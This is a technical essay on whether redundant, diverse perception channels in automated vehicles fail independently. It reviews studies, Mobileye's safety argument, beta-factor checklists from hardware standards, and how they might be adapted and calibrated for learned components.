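Combining sensors that work on different physical principles helps when a condition hides an object from one sensor but not another, as fog does with cameras and radar. The size of the benefit is less certain, because there are few public counts of how often a camera and a radar miss the same object. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) gives a related measurement for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A detector looks for images likely to mislead the network and hands over to a fallback controller. The study tried fallbacks that slow the aircraft or use additional sensors, including GPS. With a detector and fallback in place, the share of states that lead to failure fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, while the control loop slowed from 33 to 25 cycles per second. The detector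 did badly on a runway with yellow lines because its training data contained no such runway, and an extra sensor used only in the fallback can't help when the detector misses a failure.

Giving one model two views requires training only one network. A small change of viewpoint can move an object out of the conditions in which the model errs, but mistakes that don't depend on the view remain. In Nagao and Machida's simulated town, adding a second camera removed only about a fifth of the errors, counted by object, while giving the same image to a second, different model removed about half.

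A second channel can also perform a different task. For example, one channel could detect pedestrians while the other detects any solid object in the vehicle's path. An unusual posture or a bad labelling rule might make the pedestrian detector miss a person without affecting the other channel, although that channel would also stop the vehicle for some harmless objects. Comparisons that change only the task are hard to find, because designers usually also replace the learned network with fixed rules.

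A channel that isn't learned shares no training data or pretrained backbone with a learned one. *SafetyNet* (2021) checks each path proposed by a learned planner for problems such as contact with another vehicle's predicted position, and substitutes a fallback path if necessary. In simulation, this layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. Such a check covers only objects that the perception system reports, so if perception misses a pedestrian, neither the planner nor the check can respond to the danger.

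In a one-out-of-two system, diversity also increases false alarms. If two identical channels each raise a false alarm on 1% of empty scenes, they do so on the same scenes, and the system's false alarm rate is also 1%. If the channels' false alarms are independent, the rate is almost 2%. A third channel allows a vote or a choice between channels. When *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested driving systems with faults in both of the first two channels, a third channel clearly improved availability despite its own limitations.

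### Restoring damaged models

Memory faults and attacks can damage a model after release. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) combine three different networks with a voter and reload one of the networks from protected memory at timed intervals, so the reloading doesn't depend on anyone detecting the damage.

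Three networks trained on German traffic signs read 92% to 96% of the test signs correctly, and 75% to 77% after random changes to some of their weights. Before those changes, the more accurate network in an average pair also misread 44% of the signs that the less accurate one misread, compared with about 5% if failures were independent.

From these results, the researchers calculated that periodic restoration raises the reliability of the three-network system from 90.3% to 95.3%. The calculation is flawed because it has two healthy networks failing together on 2.3% of signs but a majority vote of three healthy networks failing on only 1.1%. This is impossible for networks with the same failure rates and overlap, because a majority vote fails whenever two of its members do. The calculation also gives a two-network system a higher reliability, 96.7%. This is partly because that system's voter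 gives no answer when the networks disagree, and the researchers don't count this as an error, although in a braking system it could mean hitting a pedestrian.

The driving tests don't depend on that calculation. Wen and colleagues ran three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector in the CARLA driving simulator, on eight routes with five runs each. A run lasted about 30 seconds, and the mean time before a fault damaged a network was 8 seconds. Without periodic restoration, the car collided in 33 of 40 runs. With a restoration every 3 seconds, it never collided, although 40 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision probability of up to 7%. On one route, they also tested intervals of 5, 7 and 9 seconds, and the car collided in one, two and three of five runs, respectively.

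The researchers injected weight faults into each network separately, and in the driving tests the networks became faulty one after another. Restoration works best here because it can repair one network before the next one fails. The researchers did not inject a fault that struck all three networks at once, such as glare or a compiler error, and they assumed that the voter and the restoration mechanism never fail. Reloading a network also brings back every mistake it learned in training. The results therefore support restoration as a defence against damage that accumulates in individual networks, but not against causes that the networks share from the start.

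### A verified layer behind a learned one

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The simple controller takes over when the complex one approaches an unsafe state. Perception Simplex applies this idea to obstacle detection. Its safety layer uses lidar and fixed geometric rules to determine whether an obstacle exists, without identifying it. Engineers can prove that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

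y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this they derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

The safety layer has no lane information, so it also brakes for obstacles that are not in the car's way. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) gave it the lane positions found by the learned system, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next lane. They tested this in CARLA with an obstacle that the learned system failed to detect, with ten runs for each arrangement.

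| Arrangement | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With the extension | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The car stopped under both safety layers when an obstacle was in its own lane, and it never finished the route. The extension also lets the safety layer send information about the obstacle to the learned planner. In another simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with a planner that could use this information.

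The proof of safety requires any learned function used by the safety layer to be independent of the learned obstacle detector, meaning that neither depends on the other's output, directly or through intermediate steps. Lane detection meets this condition, but an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because an error in that step could cause both the detector and its backup to fail.

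This condition concerns data flow and does not make failures statistically independent. Lane and obstacle detection can use the same sensors, and in the CARLA tests a single end-to-end network did both. Glare could therefore make the network miss a pedestrian and misplace the lane. The safety layer could then assign the pedestrian to the next lane and fail to brake.

Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when both functions are wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes a system failure through the planner, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error corrupts the safety layer. The probability of system failure is then

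- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the learned system alone;
- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the extension.

If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these come to 91%, 10% and about 51%. The paper calls the added risk marginal and places this case outside its guarantee, because a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway. Whether the added risk is marginal depends on how often both functions fail together, which the experiments did not measure.

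The guarantee also assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are stationary, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. Both layers use lidar, so a dirty lidar window could affect both at once.

### The argument for multiplying failure rates

Mobileye, a developer of self-driving systems, bases its main safety argument on using different sensors. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. A production car combines both subsystems. In *av safety demands true redundancy*, the company's chief executive compares this design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, and asks how likely both are to crash at once.

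Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made the statistical case. To show that dangerous sensing errors occur less than once in a billion cases, testers would need about 100,000 examples for each subsystem instead of about a billion for the whole. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, gives a version in hours of driving, which rests on five premises:

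1. Each subsystem can drive the car safely by itself.
2. A sensing failure counts only if it could lead to a crash.
3. Tests can show that each subsystem averages 10,000 hours between such failures.
4. The two subsystems fail independently.
5. The car is in danger only if both fail at the same time.

Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, well beyond Weast's target of one in 10 million. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but the paper's own figure of one injury crash in 50,000 hours implies 2,000 times.

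The first premise is hard to satisfy across all tasks. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "incomplete redundancy" in its analysis of sensors whose data only partly overlap. For example, radar and lidar can both measure the distance to a car, but neither can detect the colour of a traffic light. Designers therefore have to establish redundancy separately for each piece of information the car needs.

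The second premise is sensible, since an object missed far from the road may not matter. The third is practical to demonstrate, because showing a mean of 10,000 hours between failures with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars.

The fifth premise implies that either subsystem can make the car brake, so their false alarms add up. Weast argues that unnecessary braking won't cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance, but also observes that people often follow too closely.

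### Testing the independence premise

The table shows how Weast's result changes if some failures share a cause. Each hour counts as one demand, as in the original calculation.

| Share of each subsystem's failures that is common to both | Average hours between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 9.1 million |
| 1% | 990,000 |
| 5% | 200,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 |

The car can meet the target of 10 million hours only if fewer than about one failure in 1,100 has a shared cause. That is far below the 1% to 10% usual for redundant hardware. Even at 10%, the car would go twice as long between joint failures as a human driver goes between injury crashes, so the second subsystem would still be worthwhile. But the developer could no longer justify the target by testing the subsystems separately.

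Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require only approximate independence, meaning that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would, and they consider this "likely to hold". Metal objects may cause errors in radar but not in a camera, while bad weather affects the camera more than radar. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss real objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there.

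This reply is partly convincing. A false lidar detection would still make a one-out-of-two system brake, and Mobileye's second subsystem includes radar, which works well in fog. If c were 10, the failure rate allowed for each subsystem would be only about three times lower than under full independence. However, c isn't fixed. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, c is about 100 for subsystems that fail once in 10,000 hours, and it rises as they improve. Lidar can also miss real objects in fog. The physical argument doesn't cover mistakes that both subsystems learned from the same labelling rules or pretrained networks.

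*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, shows how much an estimated miss rate can depend on the assumption that sensors fail independently. In its example, a camera, a lidar and a radar miss zero, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians, respectively. The framework's estimate for a two-out-of-three vote, assuming independent failures, is 11 misses per million. If some condition made two of the sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, that estimate would be about ten times too low, and a test with 1,000 pedestrians would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

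The framework assumes independence in a first analysis and then models dependence explicitly. It specifies separate training data for each sensor's network and checks of the shared training tools. According to the framework, the parameters of beta-factor and similar models are difficult to estimate from rare failures. Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system, so the saving in test data depends on evidence other than joint tests.

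### Where separate subsystems meet again

Channels with different sensors can still share the parts that combine and use their results. Weast objects to the common practice of fusing camera, radar and lidar data in a single sensing channel. A system designed to need all three may fail when mud covers one lens, even though the other sensors still work. Separate subsystems avoid this, but each has to work without the other's evidence. Mobileye acknowledges in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a post republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, that a camera-only car is much harder to build than one that fuses all its sensors.

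BMW's system uses both approaches. A comfort channel fuses all the sensors for ordinary driving. Separate safety checks each rely on an individual sensor channel, so an error in the fused channel doesn't disable them. If two or more checks find a violation, the car switches to a fallback path.

The checks can still share other inputs. In the framework's simplified design for avoiding a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, the radar, camera and lidar channels all use the same lane estimate and the car's own measured speed. If the lane estimate is wrong, all three could detect the vehicle correctly but conclude that it is outside the lane. The framework allows the whole system to fail in 0.5 such encounters per million. A lane error that caused a collision once in a million encounters would be twice that limit, however good the three detectors were. The example leaves out lane-estimation errors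 for simplicity, but describes the estimate as itself redundant because it combines a camera with map and GPS data.

A shared map or position estimate can cause the same kind of failure. If the car's estimated position is 2 m too far to the left, both subsystems may place a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road. A shared planner can fail even when both subsystems report the pedestrian correctly, by wrongly predicting that the person will wait. If two independent subsystems each fail once in 10,000 hours, and a shared position estimate makes both fail once in a million hours, the shared estimate would cause 99% of the system's failures.

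The framework's other examples of dependence involve braking and the severity of a crash:

- A car that loses control of its steering on ice may try to stop as a fallback, but the ice also weakens its brakes.
- Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.
- Long trucks can be difficult to track, and hitting one may cause different injuries from hitting a car, so detection failures and the harm they cause are not independent.

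A joint test that compares only the detectors' outputs would miss all of these. Developers also need to test whether the car brakes in time with the map, position estimate, planner and road conditions that the channels will share in use.

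## Whether separation and diversity checklists apply to learned components

Hardware engineers rarely have enough data on joint failures to estimate a beta factor directly. Instead, they usually answer a checklist about the channels' separation, diversity and maintenance, and use a scoring table to convert the answers into a beta factor. A similar table for learned channels would be valuable because measuring how often they fail together takes so many test demands.

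### How a checklist produces a number

R. A. Humphreys published one of the first such methods in 1987. It covers eight factors in a system's design, operation and environment, and reliability engineers set the weight of each. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives the method's range as 0.01% to 30%.

In a later version of the method, an analyst grades each factor from A (poor) to E (ideal), adds up the corresponding scores and divides by 51,000. For separation, an A scores 2,400, a B 577, a C 139, a D 33 and an E 8. Each better grade cuts the score to about a quarter, so the worst grades dominate the total. Improving one factor from C to E makes little difference while another is still graded A.

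Annex D of IEC 61508-6 uses yes-or-no questions. Govardhan Rao counts 37 of them, grouped under eight defences. Each "yes" earns points, and the total determines the beta factor.

| Total points | Beta for logic units | Beta for sensors and valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 119 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 69 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

Hauge and colleagues criticise the table because individual answers affect beta too little. A team can improve the separation of its channels and still get the same beta if the total stays in the same band. The table's highest beta is also only 10%, whereas the letter-recognition networks described earlier had a fitted beta of 61%.

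The annex includes a separate beta calculation for failures that automatic self-tests detect. Shared causes often disable hardware channels at different times, so a self-test may find the first failure before the second occurs. If two networks miss the same pedestrian in the same second, a self-test has no time to catch one failure before the other.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the control systems of machinery, uses a pass mark instead of a calculated beta. According to Reer Safety's *CCF evaluation for redundant architectures*, a design needs 65 of 100 points, each measure earns all its points or none, and a pass implies a beta of 2% or less. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list 15 points for separation and 20 for diversity. A design with neither can therefore pass by earning the other 65 points.

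Other methods give partial credit. *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* gives programmable channels up to 85 points in one of the two scoring columns for being on separate circuit boards, up to 90 for separate racks, and up to 95 for separate rooms or buildings.

Separation and diversity checklists were mostly designed for hardware. IEC (2010) describes Annex D as a way to quantify hardware-related common-cause failures, and a different annex covers software. For software, the standard relies on qualitative measures, such as development and testing techniques that become stricter as the required safety level rises. A trained model counts as software under this division. An Annex D score can therefore cover a learned channel's camera, computer and wiring, but not the mistakes its network has learned.

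### How well the scores match hardware experience

Even for hardware, failure records don't always support the usual beta factors. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed new values of 11% to 20%. The industry's data handbook had given 5% to 7% for the same types of equipment. For fire dampers, the value rose from 5% to 20%.

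The estimate of beta also depends on how the failures are counted. Of 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters, 13 occurred in three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Counting every affected transmitter gives a beta of 24%, while treating each event as a double failure gives 13%. Both calculations count transmitters whether or not they belong to the same safety function, so some of these events might not have defeated any redundant system.

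Govardhan Rao compared the causes of 30 common-cause events at a railway manufacturer with the weights in the IEC table.

| Type of cause | Share of railway events | Share of the IEC table's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 34% | 52% |
| Operation | 63% | 20% |
| Environment | 3% | 28% |

The table gave a beta of only 1% for logic units and 2% for sensors, even with no credit for defences against operational causes. Thirty events from one company are too few to set new weights, but they suggest that the right weights vary between industries. The right weights could vary even more between relays and neural networks.

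### Idaho's version for software

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), from work for Idaho National Laboratory, adapts Humphreys' approach to software with two main changes. It raises the maximum beta from 0.3 to 0.999, because redundant processors often run identical software. It also replaces separation with "input similarity", because moving a processor to another room affects its software only if the move changes the operating conditions.

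To grade input similarity, the analyst calculates a ratio R from the number of components, m, and the number of input sources, s. R is zero if every component uses the same source, and s/m otherwise. A higher R earns a better grade.

Their case study is the reactor shutdown system from the earlier discussion of overlapping groups. It has eight identical processors in four divisions. The table gives these scores for the group of all eight.

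| Factor | Hardware grade and score | Software grade and score |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | B+: 212 | A: 23,976 |
| Separation, or input similarity | E: 8 | A+: 10,112 |
| Understanding | A: 1,800 | A: 7,992 |
| Analysis | D: 25 | D: 45 |
| Human interface | C: 173 | C: 379 |
| Safety culture | E: 5 | E: 7 |
| Control of the environment | D: 25 | D: 28 |
| Tests | C: 69 | C: 379 |
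| Total | 2,317 | 42,918 |
| Divided by | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| Beta | 0.045 | 0.429 |

The software beta is almost ten times the hardware beta, and 79% of it comes from the first two factors. The eight processors draw on four sets of sensors, so the ratio R is 0.5. Shorthill and colleagues grade this A+, although their printed guide appears to give it a B. A grade of B would reduce the software beta to 0.371.

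### Scoring two camera networks

Suppose a car has two forward cameras of the same type, each with its own computer and pedestrian detector. The detectors have different final layers, but their developers used the same pretrained backbone and the same training data. The detectors could score as follows on Idaho's software table.

| Factor | Grade | Score | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
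| Redundancy and diversity | B | 4,265 | The final layers differ, but not the backbone or data |
| Input similarity | D | 135 | Two cameras feed two networks, so R is 1, but the cameras are of one type |
| Understanding | A | 7,992 | Nobody can list the image features that the networks rely on |
| Analysis | C | 253 | The team has looked for shared causes in the design but has not studied joint failures |
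| Human interface | C | 379 | There are written procedures for labelling and updates, but the same staff handle both networks |
| Safety culture | D | 39 | Staff have safety training and hold regular reviews |
| Control of the environment | A | 4,995 | The car drives on public roads in any weather |
| Tests | C | 379 | The team has done long road tests, but few in fog or snow |
| Total | | 18,437 | Beta = 18.4% |

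An assessor could reasonably disagree with several of these grades. The first two matter most.

| Change to the grades | Beta |
|---|---|
| None | 18.4% |
| Diversity C, because the final layers differ substantially | 14.9% |
| Diversity A, because the backbone and data are the same | 38.1% |
| Input similarity A, because both cameras see the same scene in the same light | 42.3% |
| Diversity and input similarity both A | 62.0% |

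The difficulty is clearest in the input grade, which is based on counting sources. Counting works in a reactor, where each division has its own sensors and one faulty sensor misleads only its own division. But the same rule gives the second-best grade to two identical cameras facing a low sun, even though the glare can affect both at once.

The table also sets a minimum beta for this car. If the second channel used radar and shared no software or data with the first, both main factors could receive an E. Beta would still be 14.1%, with almost all of it coming from the A grades for understanding and the environment. A designer would therefore get little credit for replacing the camera, however many joint failures the radar prevented.

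With the other six grades as above, a copy of the detector with its own camera gets A for diversity and D for input in the table, for a beta of 38.1%. If a different detector that uses the first camera's image gets B for diversity and A for input, its beta is 42.3%. By this scoring, adding the second camera is slightly better than adding the different detector. In Nagao and Machida's simulated town, however, the different detector removed more than twice as many errors, counted by object. This result gives no reason to trust the table's ranking, though one simulation can't refute a scoring method, particularly one designed for identical components with equal failure probabilities.

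### The argument for using a checklist anyway

There is a reasonable argument for applying checklists to learned channels. Defences reduce joint failures by acting on coupling factors, and learned channels have these too, such as a shared backbone or labelling rule. A score for the defences against these factors should therefore predict the beta factor, much as it does for hardware.

The claim about defences is broadly right, but removing something the channels share does not always help. *Picking on the Same Person* found that networks fine-tuned from one backbone failed together less often, relative to chance, than networks trained from scratch on one small dataset. Channels can also fail together without any coupling factor that a checklist could find. In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty between inputs were enough to give two separately developed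 detectors the equivalent of a 3% beta, thirty times the lowest value in Idaho's table.

There is good evidence that learned channels have coupling factors. Researchers have found inherited biases in fine-tuned networks, omissions that follow labelling conventions, and a compiler fault that probably damaged the output of separately trained models. But they have rarely measured how much each factor increases joint failures, and never for two channels good enough to control a car's brakes.

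Inferring a beta from coupling factors is the weakest part of the argument. The inference works only if the checklist includes the important factors, the weights reflect their effects, and beta depends on little else. Existing checklists have no questions about pretrained models or annotators. The weights come from expert judgement. Shorthill and colleagues chose theirs to emphasise diversity and human interaction, and neither they nor Humphreys fitted the weights to failures of learned systems.

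Beta also depends on the demand profile, which the checklists leave out. As in the earlier example, a change in the share of night driving can alter beta without changing any checklist answer.

Even with correct weights, the way these methods combine scores would be a problem. Idaho's method adds them, while another method from 1987 gives each of 19 defences a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values. Shorthill and colleagues show that multiplying gives a beta of only 8.3% when 18 defences are nearly useless, at 0.99 each, and one is good, at 0.1. Neither method represents a defence that works against one cause but not another.

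Suppose glare causes 60 of every 100 joint failures of two camera networks, and a shared labelling rule causes the other 40. Replacing one camera with a radar might prevent nearly all of the 60 but none of the 40. Using a separate labelling rule for each network might instead prevent nearly all of the 40, but none of the failures from glare. If glare caused 80 of every 100 joint failures in winter, the radar would prevent a larger share of them. A checklist that awards a fixed number of points for "different sensors" therefore can't be right in both seasons.

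### Separation and diversity

Physical separation still protects the equipment. Govardhan Rao gives the example of two cameras that monitor the same event from different enclosures, so that one fault does not disable both. The separate enclosures protect against a leak or an electrical fault, but not against fog or a mistake that both networks learned. Two copies of a network in separate buildings will give the same wrong answer to the same image, even though they would score almost full marks for separation under BETAPLUS.

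Separation therefore has to be defined differently for the learned part of a channel. A useful checklist would cover whether the channels have separate recordings, labels, pretrained models and software tools. Even separation on these points may deserve little credit, since training the letter networks on separate images lowered the correlation between their errors but not how often they failed together.

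Diversity checklists apply to learned components better than separation checklists do, provided that they cover the right differences. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers it difficult to ensure that learned components are dissimilar, or to estimate how far their dissimilarity prevents common-mode faults. Festo's list gives credit for components from different manufacturers, but two manufacturers may have started from the same pretrained backbone. The evidence described earlier suggests that different sensors or views deserve more credit than a slightly different architecture.

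One hardware question in *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* applies almost unchanged to learned components. It covers whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements, without communicating with each other. For learned channels, the requirements would include the written labelling rules. Two teams that each decide what a car must detect are less likely to leave out the same pedestrians than two teams that follow the same rule.

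Diversity can also have drawbacks that a checklist score does not reflect. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians become less familiar with each device when a plant has more types of them. A developer that maintains two datasets and two compilers may likewise test each less thoroughly. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the benefit of diversity depends mainly on how correlated the channels' failures are, which a list of differences does not measure.

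### Complexity, analysis and testing

The complexity criterion is the least suited to learned channels. IEC's table gives higher scores to simple designs with few inputs and to long experience with the same hardware. A network with millions of weights would score badly on simplicity, but that score does not measure whether a second network makes the same mistakes.

The checklist's credit for experience can even favor designs whose channels are coupled. Decades of use in thousands of plants have probably exposed a relay's design faults. Users of a popular pretrained backbone may also have reported some of its weaknesses, but its popularity makes it more likely that two suppliers have chosen it. Both suppliers would then get credit for using a proven component, even though that shared choice couples their channels.

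Analysis and feedback from experience apply to learned components if the team studies the right things. Hardware analysts work through a list of ways parts can fail, such as a valve sticking open, but nobody can list every input that a network gets wrong. A team can instead examine every joint failure in its tests, trace each channel's pretrained model, and re-annotate a sample of scenes in which both channels apparently succeeded. Field records become less useful after a network is retrained.

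Environmental testing changes more than any other checklist item when the components are learned. A hardware test exposes one component to heat, vibration or moisture to check that it survives. A useful test of two perception channels exposes both to the same fog at the same time and counts how often both miss a pedestrian. Once a team has enough of these joint results, it has no reason to estimate the rate of joint failure in fog from a checklist score. Giving points for having tested in fog could also mislead, because a team would earn the same points whether the channels failed together often or never.

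### Procedures, people and the environment

For hardware, procedures mostly concern maintenance. Plants often service redundant channels at different times, so that one technician's mistake doesn't reach both before anyone notices it. The same idea works for software updates. If a developer updates one channel's compiler and waits before updating the other's, a fault in the new version can show up as a disagreement between the channels. Staggering updates doesn't help with mistakes present before the first release.

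The checklist should also cover the people who prepare the data. An annotation company that skips small figures in crowds is much like a technician who miscalibrates every sensor on a vessel, except that the error may remain in the trained model after the company corrects its procedure. Useful questions include who labelled each channel's training and test data, and whether the annotators saw a model's suggestions first.

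The competence and safety culture factor applies only partly to learned components. Better training should reduce errors, but it need not make the remaining errors differ between channels, and experience did not prevent shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment. No study in this field appears to have measured whether a strong safety culture makes two networks fail on different inputs. The Idaho table gives this factor 7% of the maximum software score, but there is no evidence that this weight suits learned channels.

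Environmental controls that keep the computers cool and dry apply unchanged. The developer cannot control the weather outside the car, which is part of the input. The nearest equivalent is to restrict where and when the car may drive, with a monitor that detects those limits. Idaho's table gives environmental control the smallest weight of the eight factors, 5% of the maximum, but in the earlier example, foggy demands accounted for nearly all of the joint failures.

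### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 requires an analysis of dependent failures wherever a design relies on independence between elements. Analysts look for links such as shared resources, shared inputs and common development errors, then justify the measures taken against them. The analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't produce a beta factor. A shared training set or backbone can fit into its categories, but the analyst has to think of including it.

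*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies functional safety standards to redundant learned components. It recommends different kinds of input, or different models, training data and development teams. It also suggests that if three or more components work independently, a simultaneous error in all of them could count as a "safe fault", which needs no further measures. That independence is hard to achieve, as shown by five letter-recognition networks that often failed together.

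US nuclear guidance from 1994 distinguishes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Two learned channels could qualify as diverse in several of these ways and still be trained on the same labels. Bao and colleagues report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to assess common-cause failures due to software and show that they have addressed the vulnerabilities.

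Bao and colleagues also describe an approach that needs no beta. In 2021 guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry group, the analyst assumes that a software fault makes the whole digital system fail, with probability 1, and calculates how much the plant's risk increases. They object that this may understate the benefit of digital systems, but it would still be an informative first step for learned channels. If the car would hit a pedestrian whenever both perception channels failed, its safety would depend on the rate of joint failures, and the developer would have to justify that rate with evidence. If a simple non-learned channel could stop the car, the unknown beta would matter less.

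The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), comes closest to a diversity checklist for learned channels. Section 10.2.4 lists eight ways redundant AI components can differ.

| Difference in TR 5469 | Shared cause that it could address |
|---|---|
| Development teams | The same assumptions about the task |
| Labelling rules | The same omissions in the labels |
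| Problem formulations | An error tied to one task, such as recognising pedestrians by posture |
| Training data | The same missing kinds of scene |
| Hardware | A fault in one type of processor |
| Sensing | Glare, darkness or fog that affects one type of sensor |
| Self-check methods | A fault that one kind of check cannot detect |
| AI technology | Weaknesses of one kind of model |

This list is a much better starting point than a hardware checklist, and its explicit mention of labelling rules is especially useful. But it has no separate entries for pretrained models, compilers or test labels. It also doesn't weight its items, so it can't be used to judge whether a second sensor is worth more than a second team.

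Two other statements in the section are too optimistic. It describes independently trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases, which the measurements of letter and photograph networks contradict. It also suggests using verification and validation to argue that the system is free from common-cause failures, with simulation to demonstrate their absence, but no finite simulation can do that. If 100,000 independent simulated demands produced no joint failures, the rate could still be up to 30 per million, and a simulator that renders fog wrongly could hide failures that real fog would cause.

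ISO/IEC presents this material as information and guidance, not as requirements. Its follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2025. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its data, its analysis and the argument that it is safe enough. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, also calls for a structured safety argument with evidence. Developers can justify a claim of independence under either document, but neither provides a table for converting differences between two networks into a beta factor.

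### What would calibrate a checklist

Calibration would require many pairs of learned channels with known differences. Assessors would score each pair before researchers run both channels on the same demands and record their joint failures. Researchers would then fit the weights to some pairs and test whether those weights predict the joint failures of the others. The test pairs should come from different developers and datasets to show whether the score works beyond one company's networks.

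Testing channels of moderate quality would require a manageable amount of data. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the true beta is 5%, a test of 400,000 independent demands should produce about 20 joint failures. The 95% confidence interval for beta would run from about 3% to 8%. That is imprecise for one pair, but testing many pairs could still show which differences matter.

Covering every combination would be harder. If researchers varied six factors, such as the sensor, recordings, labels, backbone, compiler and task, and each could be shared or separate, there would be 64 combinations. They could test fewer if the effects added up, but in the earlier fog example the benefit of more training data depended on whether the sensors lost sight of the same pedestrians. Reusing channels across pairs reduces the training needed, since 20 channels form 190 pairs, but the 190 results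 are not independent because one unusual channel appears in 19 of the pairs.

Two assessors should score every pair independently. The camera example produced betas from 15% to 62% for the same car, so the study would need to show that assessors can agree before it could validate their scores. Assessors are likely to disagree less on a checklist of facts, such as the hash of the original weights file, than on one that requires a grade from A to E.

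The results might not extend to more reliable channels, because error correlation could rise or fall as networks improve. Weights fitted to detectors that fail once in 1,000 demands would need checking before use on detectors that fail once in a million, and that check takes nearly as much data as a direct joint test.

A calibrated score would still help designers compare options before they build the second channel. The oil and gas industry has a workable method for this. Hauge and colleagues start with a generic beta measured for a type of equipment, then adjust it using a checklist written for that type. SINTEF's *PDS data handbook* (2021) later updated the beta factors using a greatly expanded set of operational data. A similar method for learned channels would start with a type of pair, such as two cameras or a camera and a radar, and a stated demand profile.

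No single developer is likely to have enough pairs. The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage and in 1994 started an international exchange of common-cause records, which by 2014 covered nine countries. Car makers could also pool records without sharing their networks and recordings, which are much more sensitive. For each pair, they would need to share the four counts from the joint test, the operating conditions, the definition of failure and what the channels had in common.
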